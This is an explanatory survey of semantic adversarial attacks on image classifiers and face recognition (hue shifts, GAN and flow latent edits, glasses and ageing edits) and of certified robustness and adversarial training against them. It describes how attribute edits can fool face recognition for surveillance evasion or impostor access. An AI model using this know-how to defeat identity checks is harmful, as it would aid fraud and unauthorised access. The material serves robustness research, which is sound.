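# Adversarial attacks on semantic image attributes and certified robustness against them

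## Background: adversarial images, attributes and certificates

A semantic adversarial attack fools an image-recognition system by changing something in a picture that a person could name. For example, the attacker puts glasses on a face or makes a sunny street rainy, and the system gives a wrong answer where any human viewer would still give the right one. Most research on adversarial examples instead concerns faint noise spread over the pixels, usually too weak to see. Certified robustness, a defense against adversarial attacks, means a mathematical proof that the system's answer stays the same over a stated range of changes to the picture.

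People study such edits for two reasons. The first is that attackers could use them to fool face recognition, which is used for surveillance and access control. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a missed match lets a criminal evade surveillance, while a false match lets an impostor gain access. The attacker in that paper edits a digital photograph, such as one requested for a bank's online identity check, by slightly ageing the face or turning the head.

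The other reason is that deployed systems encounter new haircuts, fog and evening light even when nobody is attacking them. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) gives changing weather as something a self-driving car's vision should withstand. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same concern about models that match pictures with written descriptions, because the objects they encounter in use vary in shape, size and style. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) argued that a system that never makes a confident mistake is protected from both accidents and attacks. Without such a guarantee, the two reasons call for different evidence. An attacker will search for a shade of hair that breaks the system, however odd, so how often that shade normally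 occurs hardly matters to a bank. Fog isn't chosen to cause errors, so a carmaker cares much more about how often the harmful conditions occur.

### Classifiers, margins and the pixel budget

An image classifier is a function. Its input x is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1; a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. Its output is one score for each class it knows. Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of class c, and f(x) for the classifier's answer, which is the class with the highest score. If y is the true label, the margin is the lead of the right class over its nearest rival:

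$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} s_c(x).$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. An attack is an attempt to push the margin below zero, and a certificate shows that no change in a stated set can do so.

Face recognition fits this scheme with a small adjustment. The system turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and labels two photographs "same person" when the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. The operator chooses the threshold to keep the rate of false matches below a tolerable level, such as 0.01. For two photographs of the same person, the true label is "same person" and the margin is the similarity minus the threshold.

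An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an input that the model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why slight differences are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and each value shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times n times the average size of a weight. With 150,000 values, weights that average 0.01 in size and an ε of 0.007, the score rises by about 10, although each value moves by less than one per cent of its range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they are close enough to it, and a shift of 0.007 per value changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

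To make "slightly" precise, researchers require the changed image to lie within a fixed distance ε of the original, called the attacker's pixel budget. Most work uses one of two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, so under an $\ell_\infty$ budget every value may change at once, but none by more than ε. The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them. The set of images within the budget is called a ball, whatever its shape.

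A gradient attack computes how to change every pixel value at once to increase the model's error the most, then moves the image a small step in that direction. Projected gradient descent repeats this step many times and pulls the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this attack central to the field.

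Besides limiting the attacker, a small budget lets a researcher know the label of the changed picture without asking anybody, because faint noise does not turn a cat into a dog. Closeness to the original is sufficient for an adversarial image to get past human viewers, but it is not necessary, as *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) states explicitly. Mądry and colleagues described an attacker by a set of allowed changes and used the $\ell_\infty$ ball as that set. Attribute edits supply one of the fuller notions of image similarity that they called an important direction for later work.

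### Attributes, generative models and editors

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes visual attributes as observable properties that people have names for, such as black hair or blonde hair. An attribute must also be able to change without changing the correct label, which excludes class names such as "cat". Joshi and colleagues similarly divide a picture of a face into invariant features that determine who the person is and modifiable attributes such as hair colour and glasses.

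The division between attribute and label depends on the task. Glasses are an attribute for a system that identifies people, but the label for one that checks whether drivers are wearing them. Colour is an attribute for a classifier that tells cars from lorries, but not for one that sorts cars by paint. The division also depends on the amount of change. A face aged by five years is still recognisable as the same person, but with a big enough change of age, even the person's friends may not recognise it. An attribute is therefore of little use in an argument about robustness unless the argument states how much the attribute may change.

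Some image edits follow a simple formula, such as brightening a picture by adding a constant to every pixel value. No formula adds glasses to a face, so researchers make that kind of edit with a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. In one well-known kind, the generative adversarial network, a generator makes images from random codes while a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and the generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. After training, a small change to the code tends to change the picture in ways a person could describe in words, such as turning the head or lightening the hair, instead of altering scattered pixels. A latent direction is a direction in the space of codes along which mostly one attribute changes.

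To edit an existing photograph with such a model, one first finds a code that reproduces the photograph, then changes the code and generates a new image from it. Shapira and colleagues edit faces this way and limit the change to the code so that a human still sees the same person. Other models take the photograph and the desired attributes directly as inputs. Neither method gives perfect control. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes cannot be fully separated in practice. This problem is called entanglement, and it means that an edit intended only to age a face may also thin its hair.

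Four symbols, most of them from the same paper by Joshi and his co-authors, cover all of these cases:

- **f** is the target model, the classifier or recognition system under attack or under proof.
- **y** is the true label of the image x.
- **G** is the editor. It takes an image x and a list a of attribute settings, one number per attribute, and returns the edited image G(x, a). It may be a formula or a generative model.
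- **A** is the attribute range, the set of settings a that the attacker may use or that a proof has to cover.

An attack looks for a setting a in A such that f(G(x, a)) differs from y while a person looking at G(x, a) would still say y. A certificate proves that no such setting exists. It does so by showing that f(G(x, a)) = y for every a in A, or, in terms of the margin,

$$\min_{a \in A} \; m(G(x,a)) > 0.$$

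The second definition, unlike the first, does not include a person's judgement. Human judgement enters a certificate only through the choice of A and G, which is made before the proof. If A is so large that G produces a different person's face at its edge, the certificate still holds, but it proves that the model keeps the original label where the label should change. The certificate also does not cover real changes of hair or weather that G renders badly or cannot render. This shortfall, called the coverage error, affects every proof about edits.

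Definitions of a successful attack can also ignore how a person would label the edited image. Joshi and colleagues count an attack as successful when f(G(x, a)) differs from f(x), the model's answer on the original. If an edit changed the correct label and the model gave the new correct label, this rule would still count the attack as a success.

### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Much of the literature treats attribute edits as a kind of unrestricted adversarial example. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x that looks realistic to people and for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where f is the classifier and the oracle o gives the label that people would choose. The definition does not refer to an original image or a distance from it. For example, an attacker with a pixel budget can deface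 an existing stop sign, but one without that limit could make a new sign, smaller and in a different font, that drivers read easily and the classifier gets wrong. The definition includes adversarial examples within a pixel budget as a special case and, taken literally, also includes any ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies.

Other researchers define the term differently. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that every human judge agreed was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. The attacker won if the model confidently gave the other answer, though the model was free to abstain. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) argued in *SCOOTER* that the term had never been rigorously defined for altered images, and wrote a stricter definition. The model must classify the original image correctly and the altered one wrongly, the change must be one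 that no pixel-space norm describes, and the majority label from human labellers must stay the same. Unlike Song's definition, theirs also requires that viewers, on average, rate the altered image as hardly more "modified" than real images from the same source.

That last condition allows visible changes, since a viewer who never saw the original may find nothing suspicious in a woman with blonde hair. It rules out clumsy edits, such as glasses that look pasted on, even when the face is still recognisable. Whether to count these edits depends on the purpose. A human border guard would notice the bad glasses, but no one is there to notice them at an automatic gate. To cover both situations, a semantic adversarial example is defined as an image G(x, a) that keeps its correct label y but that f misclassifies, whether or not the edit would be detected.

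### Measured and certified robustness

Researchers usually test a classifier's robustness, under a pixel budget or an attribute range, by running an attack on each image in a test set and reporting the fraction that the model still classifies correctly. This fraction, called measured robustness, shows only that no attack tried so far has succeeded on the images the model got right. As Mądry and colleagues point out, one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst case.

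A classifier's measured accuracy can be much lower under a stronger attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a classifier of small colour photographs keeps an accuracy of 51.31% under projected gradient descent, while the same classifier keeps 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Accuracy measured under attribute edits deserves more suspicion than accuracy measured under pixel attacks, which have been refined for a decade and have a standard bundle for testing.

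Certified robustness is the fraction of test images for which a model has been proved robust. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and verifiers as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Attacks overestimate robustness because they miss some adversarial examples, and verifiers underestimate it because they fail to prove robustness for some images on which the model is robust. The gap between the two figures consists of images that no attack has broken and no proof covers.

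Certificates are either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate is a proof without qualification. A probabilistic certificate comes from an algorithm that draws random samples, usually to average a classifier's answers over many random changes to the input, and it carries a stated confidence such as 99.9%. At that confidence, if an image is not robust, the algorithm has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying it. The 0.1% limits the chance of a sampling error, not the fraction of edits in A that change the classifier's answer. Unless such an error occurred, no edit in A changes the answer for a certified image.

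Verifiers, the algorithms that produce deterministic certificates, can also be complete or incomplete. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may do neither, even when the property holds. It typically computes a lower bound on the smallest margin, because computing the exact value takes too long. If the smallest margin over A is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 is enough to prove robustness, but a lower bound of −0.2 is not, even though the classifier is equally robust in both cases.

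Complete verification is NP-complete even for networks built from the simplest common units, and De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Bounds that take less computation can handle larger networks, but they are usually too loose to prove anything about a network with ordinary training. Researchers therefore often train networks specifically to be easy to verify, which lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. According to De Palma, the best certifiable networks still offer a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than networks trained only to withstand attacks.

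A certificate of any kind applies only to a specified set of images. Song and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that had deterministic certificates for 94.2% of the test images, covering changes up to an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1. They used a generative model to make new digits from scratch, searching its latent codes for images that the classifier got wrong, and then asked crowd workers to identify the digits. In 88.8% of cases, the majority saw the intended digit. Every certificate remained valid because the new digits were not within 0.1 of the certified images.

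## How attribute edits enlarge the set of adversarial inputs

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Around the original x, a pixel budget and an attribute range give the attacker two different sets of images to choose from:

$$B(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad E(x) = \{G(x,a) : a \in A\}.$$

The ball B(x) extends a short distance in all 150,528 directions. The set of edits E(x) has at most as many dimensions as there are attributes, so it is a curve for one attribute and a curved surface for two, but it may extend far from x.

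Under the common budget ε = 8/255, about 0.031, changing all 150,528 values in an image by the full ε gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12. This is the maximum distance the budget allows. Adding dark glasses to a face can exceed it. If the glasses cover 5% of the values, about 7,526, and darken each by 0.5, the $\ell_2$ distance is √(7,526 × 0.5²), or about 43, even though the other 95% of the values are unchanged. Each darkened value changes by about 16 times the per-pixel limit.

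Adding glasses changes some pixel values by more than 0.031, so the edited image lies outside the ball, the set of images whose values are all within 0.031 of the original's. Almost no image in the ball is an attribute edit, because changing 150,528 values independently produces speckle, and no setting of hair colour or brightness does that. The two sets overlap close to the original. Brightening an image by a constant b raises every value by b, so a brightening of up to 0.031 is an attribute edit that stays inside the ball. If the attacker may brighten or darken by up to 0.2, about 84% of that range falls outside the ball.

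A single ball wide enough to include the image with glasses would need ε = 0.5. A ball that wide around any image also contains a plain grey rectangle, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint. The budget would then no longer ensure that the original label still applies to every image in the ball, which is much of the reason for having a budget.

An attacker who can use either attribute edits or noise has the union of the two sets of adversarial inputs, and one who can apply both to the same picture has even more. Suppose the classifier's margin on a photograph is 1.0, adding glasses lowers it by 0.7, and the most effective noise lowers it by 0.6. Neither change alone flips the answer, but together they do if their effects roughly add up.

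### What the attacker loses and gains with few dimensions

Attribute edits have few dimensions, which limits how much they can change a classifier's score. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, noise that changes each value by at most 8/255 can move the score by about 47. Brightening, unlike noise, changes all the values in the same direction, so the effects of positive and negative weights offset each other. If their signs were random, the weights would typically sum to around 0.01 × √150,528, or about 4, and even a brightening of 0.2 would move the score by less than 1.

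Joshi and colleagues proved a related result for a linear classifier that separates two normally distributed classes. Their upper bound on the error under attack depends on the number of attributes, while the corresponding bound for pixel noise depends on the dimension of the image. The theorem still restricts the edit to a pixel limit ε, so it accounts for the attacker's disadvantage of having few dimensions to work with but not for the advantage of making larger pixel changes.

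A set with few dimensions is also easier to search. Joshi and colleagues compared their attribute edits with pixel attacks on a classifier that predicts gender from faces. They set the pixel budget to the largest $\ell_\infty$ distance that their multi-attribute edits had covered, so the pixel ball contained all of those edits and a perfect pixel attack would do at least as well. The edits reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower optimisation method, reduced it to 0%. Projected gradient descent left accuracy at 26.2% and a single gradient step left it at 91.6%, so these two weaker attacks missed adversarial images that were within the budget.

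### Shifting hue and saturation

The handicap matters less on real classifiers than the linear model suggests. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) gave an early demonstration using only two dimensions. It started from a finding in psychology that people name unfamiliar objects by shape more than by colour, so a recoloured object should keep its label.

One attack represents each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). It adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, leaving the value unchanged. Such a shift can far exceed the usual limits on how much each pixel may change. For example, a third of a turn around the wheel changes pure red, (1, 0, 0) in RGB, into pure green, (0, 1, 0). The attack searches for a harmful shift at random. Each trial draws a hue shift from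 the whole wheel and a saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens with each trial, so that it tries mild saturation changes first. The search stops when the model first misclassifies the image or after 1,000 trials.

The accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary network, fell from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. The first guess was enough to fool the network on more than 14% of the pictures. A thousand guesses cover two dimensions about as densely as a 32-by-32 grid, but a grid over the pixel ball would need $2^{3072}$ points even for pictures this small and with only two settings per value.

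To check that their colour shifts weren't just another form of pixel noise, Hosseini and Poovendran also ran the attack on the classifier of Mądry and colleagues. That classifier was trained on images altered by projected gradient descent and was the strongest defence against pixel noise at the time. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%.

The drops are probably this large because colour helps a classifier on ordinary photographs, where ships tend to appear with blue water and frogs with green leaves. If so, training aligns the weights along the hue direction, and they don't cancel as weights with random signs would.

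The experiment's weak point is its images. To support the claim that the objects remain recognisable, *Semantic Adversarial Examples* relies on sample images and the psychology of shape rather than labels from viewers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) criticises the results as unrealistic and the search space as limited to two dimensions. A purple frog is still a frog, so the lack of realism matters mainly where somebody might notice the edit. If anything, the small search space makes the attack's success more striking.

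### Attacking pixel-trained models with attribute edits

Adversarial training means training a classifier on images that an attack has altered, with their correct labels. Below, "pixel-trained" describes a model trained this way on pixel noise. Hosseini and Poovendran's test suggests that pixel training gives almost no protection against attribute edits, but three later studies, each using a different editing method, had three different results.

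*Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) uses a normalizing flow, a generative model built from reversible steps, so each image has exactly one latent code and each code decodes to exactly one image. The attack encodes a CIFAR-10 picture, moves the code by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1 in three gradient steps, and decodes the result. On average, this moved the picture by an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.6, with a largest single change of 0.44, while a pixel attack with a budget of 0.03 moved it by 1.1. The decoded pictures still looked more like real ones, scoring 3.65 on a standard measure of distance from the training photographs, compared with 23.61 for the pixel attack.

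However, the flow attack is an imperfect substitute for an attribute edit. A flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and none of them corresponds to a named attribute. The attacker therefore searches a region with all 3,072 dimensions that extends much farther than the pixel ball in some directions, rather than a low-dimensional set of changes to named attributes.

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) edited celebrity faces with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network that builds a face from coarse features to fine ones. The coarse part of a face's code controls attributes such as pose, and the fine part mostly controls colouring. Their attack keeps the coarse part of a photograph's code, replaces the fine part with that of a random face, then adjusts it by gradient steps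 until a classifier, such as a smile detector, gives the wrong answer. They assumed that the fine part never affects the label.

The third editor comes from *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). One of the paper's classifiers predicts gender from faces shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker changes how much the person smiles.

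In the table, each cell gives a model's accuracy on unaltered pictures and then its accuracy under the attribute attack, in per cent.

| Study and edit | Ordinary training | Pixel training | Training on the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran, hue and saturation | 93.6 → 5.7 | 87.3 → 8.4 | 89.9 → 69.1 |
| Yüksel and colleagues, flow code | 95.2 → 58.8 | about 85 → 36.2 | 96.6 → 76.4 |
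| Gowal and colleagues, fine style (smile detector) | 90.2 → 18.6 | 91.1 → 60.9 | 92.3 → 74.6 |
| Gao and colleagues, amount of smile | 95.7 → 88.3 | 94.8 → 90.7 | 94.0 → 94.2 |

Pixel training made the model more vulnerable to the flow attack, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy. The pixel-trained model lost 57% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary model lost 38%. Pixel training helped a great deal under the StyleGAN attack, and not only for the smile detector. Gowal and colleagues saw an improvement on all four of their face tasks, although accuracy on the hardest one rose only from 0.2% to 9.7%.

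Overlap between the two sets could explain part of the disagreement. In a separate experiment with coloured handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues found that pixel training also helped, and they attributed this to the pixel budget, which already allows slight changes of colour. Fine-style edits to faces also change mostly colour. Hue shifts do too, but they range over the whole colour wheel, far beyond the changes used in pixel training.

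A pixel-trained model could also do well against an attribute attack without being any more robust to the attribute, if the attack adds adversarial noise too faint to see along with the visible edit. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues found such noise in DiffPrivate, an attack on face recognition that edits faces with a diffusion model (a generative model that produces an image by removing noise step by step). The attack succeeded much less often after they compressed the edited pictures as JPEG files, which removes faint noise but would hardly affect a visible edit such as a pair of glasses.

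It is hard to say whether this happened in the StyleGAN experiment. The fine part of the code has 5,120 numbers, which leaves room for hidden noise. But Shapira and colleagues found no clear sign of noise in their attack, which works through a later version of StyleGAN. Gowal and colleagues also shrank every output to 64 by 64 pixels, which would remove the faintest detail. Overlap therefore seems the better explanation. Either way, a defender can't assume that pixel training will help against an attribute edit that nobody has tested.

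### Training on the edits

Training on the edits themselves gave the best accuracy under attack in every row of the table, but the results depend on how the edits are chosen. Hosseini and Poovendran raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1% by training on random colour shifts. Gowal and colleagues' smile detector reached only 23.5% when trained on faces with random fine styles, against 74.6% when they searched for the most damaging style at each step. On the other three tasks, random styles gave almost no improvement. The number of dimensions probably explains the difference again, because random draws soon cover the range of the two numbers that define a colour shift, but not of the 5,120 that define a fine style.

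Searching for edits also helps when the generative model was trained on skewed data. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on digits of which 99.9% were red, used it to generate training images for a linear classifier, and tested the classifier on red, green and blue digits. Its accuracy was 53.6% with random edits, which rarely produced green or blue digits, and 85.0% with searched edits. When all three colours were equally common, random edits did slightly better, at 88.6% against 85.1%.

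Training on pixel perturbations usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and researchers long suspected that any training for robustness would. Training on attribute edits can raise it. Gowal and colleagues trained on edits found by search and improved clean accuracy on all four tasks, with the smile detector making 21% fewer errors. Yüksel and colleagues gained 1.4 percentage points with the full training set, and with only 5% of it accuracy rose from 64.1% to 80.4%. Both groups explain these gains in much the same way. Real photographs occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, and pixel perturbations push an image out of that region, so the model is trained on inputs that will never occur in use. A good edit stays inside the region and serves as an extra training photograph.

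If that is right, the gain should depend on the quality of the editor, and some evidence suggests it does. When Yüksel and colleagues replaced the flow with a model that reproduces images only approximately, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, from 95.2% to 94.2%. Training on Hosseini and Poovendran's arbitrary recolourings lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. But the explanation doesn't account for everything, because AGAT, an earlier attribute-only training method that Gao and colleagues tested for comparison, lowered accuracy on faces by 1.7 points with edits as natural as a change of smile.

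The figures from Gao and colleagues may be unreliable. The AGAT model in the last row of the table is slightly more accurate under attack than on unaltered images, and on images of prostate tissue the same method's accuracy rises from 76.2% to 87.9% under attack. An attack that can leave an image unchanged should not raise accuracy, so either the search was weak or the measurements are noisy.

### Training on edits and noise together

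None of this makes a model safe against both noise and edits. Gao and colleagues attacked their models with noise as well as with edits. On small clothing images, with rotation as the edit, models trained with AGAT had 7.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 6.2% for ordinary training. On faces, accuracy was 35.8% with AGAT and 10.4% with ordinary training, so the AGAT model still misclassified nearly two in three images.

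Their own attack edits the attribute, adds noise from a trained generator network, and then follows the gradient to adjust the attribute setting and the noise together. The noise budget on faces was 0.01, a third of what earlier work had used. Against a model with ordinary training, the joint attack reduced accuracy only slightly more than projected gradient descent alone, to 7.8% rather than 10.4%.

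The joint attack causes a much larger drop against the pixel-trained model, from 90.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent to 50.4%, but the smile edit accounts for only about 5 of those 40 points. Noise from a generator network, with no edit, lowered the same model's accuracy to 55.4%. Projected gradient descent had therefore overstated the model's robustness to noise by about 35 points.

Training on the joint attack worked well in these tests. The face classifier's accuracy was 94.1% under edits and 89.1% under the joint attack. Across the four datasets, the training lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points. But the tests used small images, mostly easy tasks, one edited attribute at a time and a small noise budget.

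Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, chained changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with pixel noise. The order of the steps affects the result, so the attacker can choose the order as well as the strength of each step. For example, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.91 if it is brightened by 0.2 and then multiplied by 1.3 for contrast, but 0.85 if it is multiplied first. Choosing the order by optimisation instead of at random raised the attack's success rate by an average of 7% on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes, and 9% on CIFAR-10.

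They then trained models on these chains. *CARBEN* (2022), a public leaderboard for combined attacks, compares the resulting model with a pixel-trained one of the same design. On harder pictures, training on chains raised accuracy under attribute attacks from 9.0% to 36.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 62.4% to 60.0% and accuracy under the pixel attacks of AutoAttack from 28.9% to 20.9%. Under the full chain of edits and noise, the new model's accuracy was 11.7%, higher than the pixel-trained model's 3.1% but still too low to rely on.

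### Face recognition in 2026

Shapira and colleagues studied the same question in face recognition, using seven popular networks, including a vision transformer. They say nobody had tried adversarial training against general face edits in this field because existing attacks were either too slow or too weak to run inside a training loop. Their attack, BoundStyle, searches within an $\ell_2$ limit on the change to the latent code for the face that the recognition system rates as least similar to the person's enrolled photograph. It is about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate.

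Their defence, StyleAT, fine-tunes a network jointly on unaltered faces, faces edited by a quick version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with added pixel noise. It raised robust accuracy against the full-strength attack by up to 28.6% over undefended models, compared with at most 6.0% for defences designed for other threats. Those defences included training on adversarial patches, which had helped against printed glasses, and simple filters such as blurring. Adding the pixel noise did not reduce robustness against BoundStyle, so the trade-off seen on the ImageNet leaderboard isn't inevitable, at least in that direction.

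StyleAT also raised accuracy by up to 46.3% against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. This is better evidence than most earlier studies offer, since they mainly tested their models with the editor used in training. But some of the gain may be ordinary pixel robustness, because DiffPrivate adds faint noise to its edits and StyleAT trains on faint noise. The results for DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the input before recognition, are a reason to suspect this. DiffPure worked against DiffPrivate but made recognition worse against BoundStyle, whose edits showed no clear sign of noise to remove.

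## The models that carry out the edits

The models that edit images range from one line of arithmetic to networks with a billion parameters. Those that have to learn more of the edit can change more attributes, but it is harder to know what else they have changed.

### Formulas

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give formulas for the common colour edits. For brightness and contrast, every pixel value x becomes

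$$G(x, a_b, a_c) = \mathrm{clip}\big((1 + a_c)\,x + a_b\big), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(v) = \min(\max(v, 0), 1).$$

$a_b$ brightens or darkens the image, $a_c$ stretches or compresses the range of pixel values, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Clipping can destroy detail. With $a_b = 0.2$ and contrast unchanged, the values 0.85 and 0.95 both become 1, so two shades of a cloud both turn white.

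Hue takes more work because it isn't one of the three numbers stored for a pixel. Let m be the smallest of the pixel's red, green and blue values, d the gap between the smallest and the largest, and h the hue, measured from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel. The edit moves the hue to $h' = (h + a_h) \bmod 6$ and computes the new red, green and blue values. In a form equivalent to the one Mohapatra and colleagues use, they are

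$$r' = m + d\,\mathrm{clip}(|h'-3|-1), \quad g' = m + d\,\mathrm{clip}(2-|h'-2|), \quad b' = m + d\,\mathrm{clip}(2-|h'-4|).$$

A dull orange pixel, (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), has m = 0.2, d = 0.6 and h = 1/3. Setting $a_h = 2$ rotates the hue by a third of a turn to h′ = 7/3, which gives the green (0.2, 0.8, 0.4).

For saturation s, the edit moves each of the three values towards or away from the pixel's lightness l, the midpoint of its largest and smallest values. The red value r becomes

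$$r' = l + (r - l)\,\frac{\mathrm{clip}(s + a_s)}{s},$$

and green and blue change in the same way. At a new saturation of 0, all three equal l and the pixel is grey. A pixel that is grey to begin with has s = 0, which the formula can't divide by, so software has to leave it alone.

With all settings at zero, these formulas return the original picture exactly. Their weakness is that they depend only on a pixel's colour, not on what the pixel shows, so a hue shift that turns a red car green also turns the driver's face green.

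### Networks that take the attribute as an input

Researchers train editing networks on separate photographs with labels such as "glasses" or "smiling". The training data contains no examples of a correct edit, because pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the person wears glasses, from which a network could learn to add them, are hard to collect.

Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, got around this by hiding the attribute and then giving it back. An encoder compresses a 256 by 256 photograph into a code of 2,048 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the photograph from the code and the attribute settings. If the training stopped there, the decoder would ignore the settings, since the code already shows whether the face has glasses. So a discriminator learns to predict the attribute from the code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. Once the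 code no longer reveals the glasses, the decoder has to rely on the setting, and changing the setting changes the face. For a photograph x with attributes a, the encoder and decoder minimise

$$\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x), a) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log P(1 - a \mid \mathrm{Enc}(x)),$$

where P is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong attribute values. A large λ removes too much information from the code and blurs the picture, while a small one leaves the settings with little effect. Lample and colleagues began at zero and raised λ to 0.0001 over 500,000 training steps.

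They also asked people whether each picture was a real photograph. In the glasses test, people judged 88.6% of the real photographs to be real, along with 78.8% of the faces the network rebuilt without an edit and 45.3% of the faces with glasses added or removed. Smile edits were the most reliable. Viewers recognized the intended expression 97.1% of the time, but judged only 31.4% of those faces to be real.

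Lample and colleagues vary each attribute continuously after training, although the training labels are only 0 and 1. The loss doesn't determine what a face at 0.5 or 2 should look like, but an attacker can still use those values.

Entanglement makes Fader Networks hard to train on several attributes at once. Joshi and colleagues got around this by chaining networks that each edit one attribute. Each network in the chain encodes and rebuilds the image, so blur presumably accumulates.

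He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, argued that hiding the attribute was a mistake. Attributes describe the face, so an encoder can't strip them out without losing other information, and the results look overly smooth. AttGAN leaves the code alone and puts the constraints on the output instead. Its training loss has three parts:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{cls}} + L_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

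The reconstruction loss $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ penalises differences from the original image when the attribute settings are unchanged. The classification loss $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ penalises an edited face when the attributes a classifier predicts for it don't match the requested ones. The adversarial loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ penalises faces that a discriminator can distinguish from real photographs.

AttGAN's classification loss covers every attribute on the list, so an edit to hair colour that also changed the apparent gender would raise the loss. The background isn't on the list, so only the reconstruction loss covers it, and that loss never applies to an edited picture because there is no correct version to compare it with. Still, Joshi and colleagues found that AttGAN reconstructed faces more steadily than Fader Networks, and they could use a version with 13 attributes.

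*StarGAN* (2017) uses a single generator for every attribute and has no separate code. The generator takes a photograph and a target label and produces the edited photograph. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) explains that a classifier checks the requested attribute and a cycle-consistency loss preserves the rest. Under this loss, editing the result back to the original label should return the original photograph. The loss constrains only the round trip, so it would not penalise an edit that changed the shirt as well as the hair if the reverse edit restored both.

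The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) says that StarGAN mostly changes local areas and gives one result per label, so a request for blond hair always produces the same blond on a given face. StarGAN v2 replaces the label with a style code, a list of numbers that can describe many versions of the same attribute.

### Directions in a latent space

StyleGAN learns to make faces without attribute labels, so its latent codes come with no slider for age or glasses. A method called InterFaceGAN finds one afterwards. It generates many faces, sorts them with an attribute classifier, and fits a linear separator: the flat boundary that best divides the codes of faces with glasses from the codes of faces without. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, its normal n, is the latent direction for glasses. If z is the code of the photograph x and Gen is the generator,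 the editor is

$$G(x, a) = \mathrm{Gen}(z + a\,n).$$

When $n$ has length 1, the move shifts the code by exactly $a$ relative to the glasses boundary. It also shifts the code by $a\,(n \cdot n_j)$ relative to the boundary of any other attribute, where $n_j$ is that boundary's unit normal. For example, if the directions for old age and glasses meet at 60 degrees, $n \cdot n_j$ is 0.5, so a move of 3 towards old age is also a move of 1.5 towards glasses.

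In *AttDiff-GAN*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three editors that rely on latent directions. All three sometimes added glasses when the edit was only supposed to make the face older.

Subtracting the overlap and moving along $n - (n \cdot n_j)\,n_j$ is only a partial remedy, because it corrects only for attributes that somebody has thought to measure. In the example, a move of 3 then goes 2.25 towards old age and 0 towards glasses.

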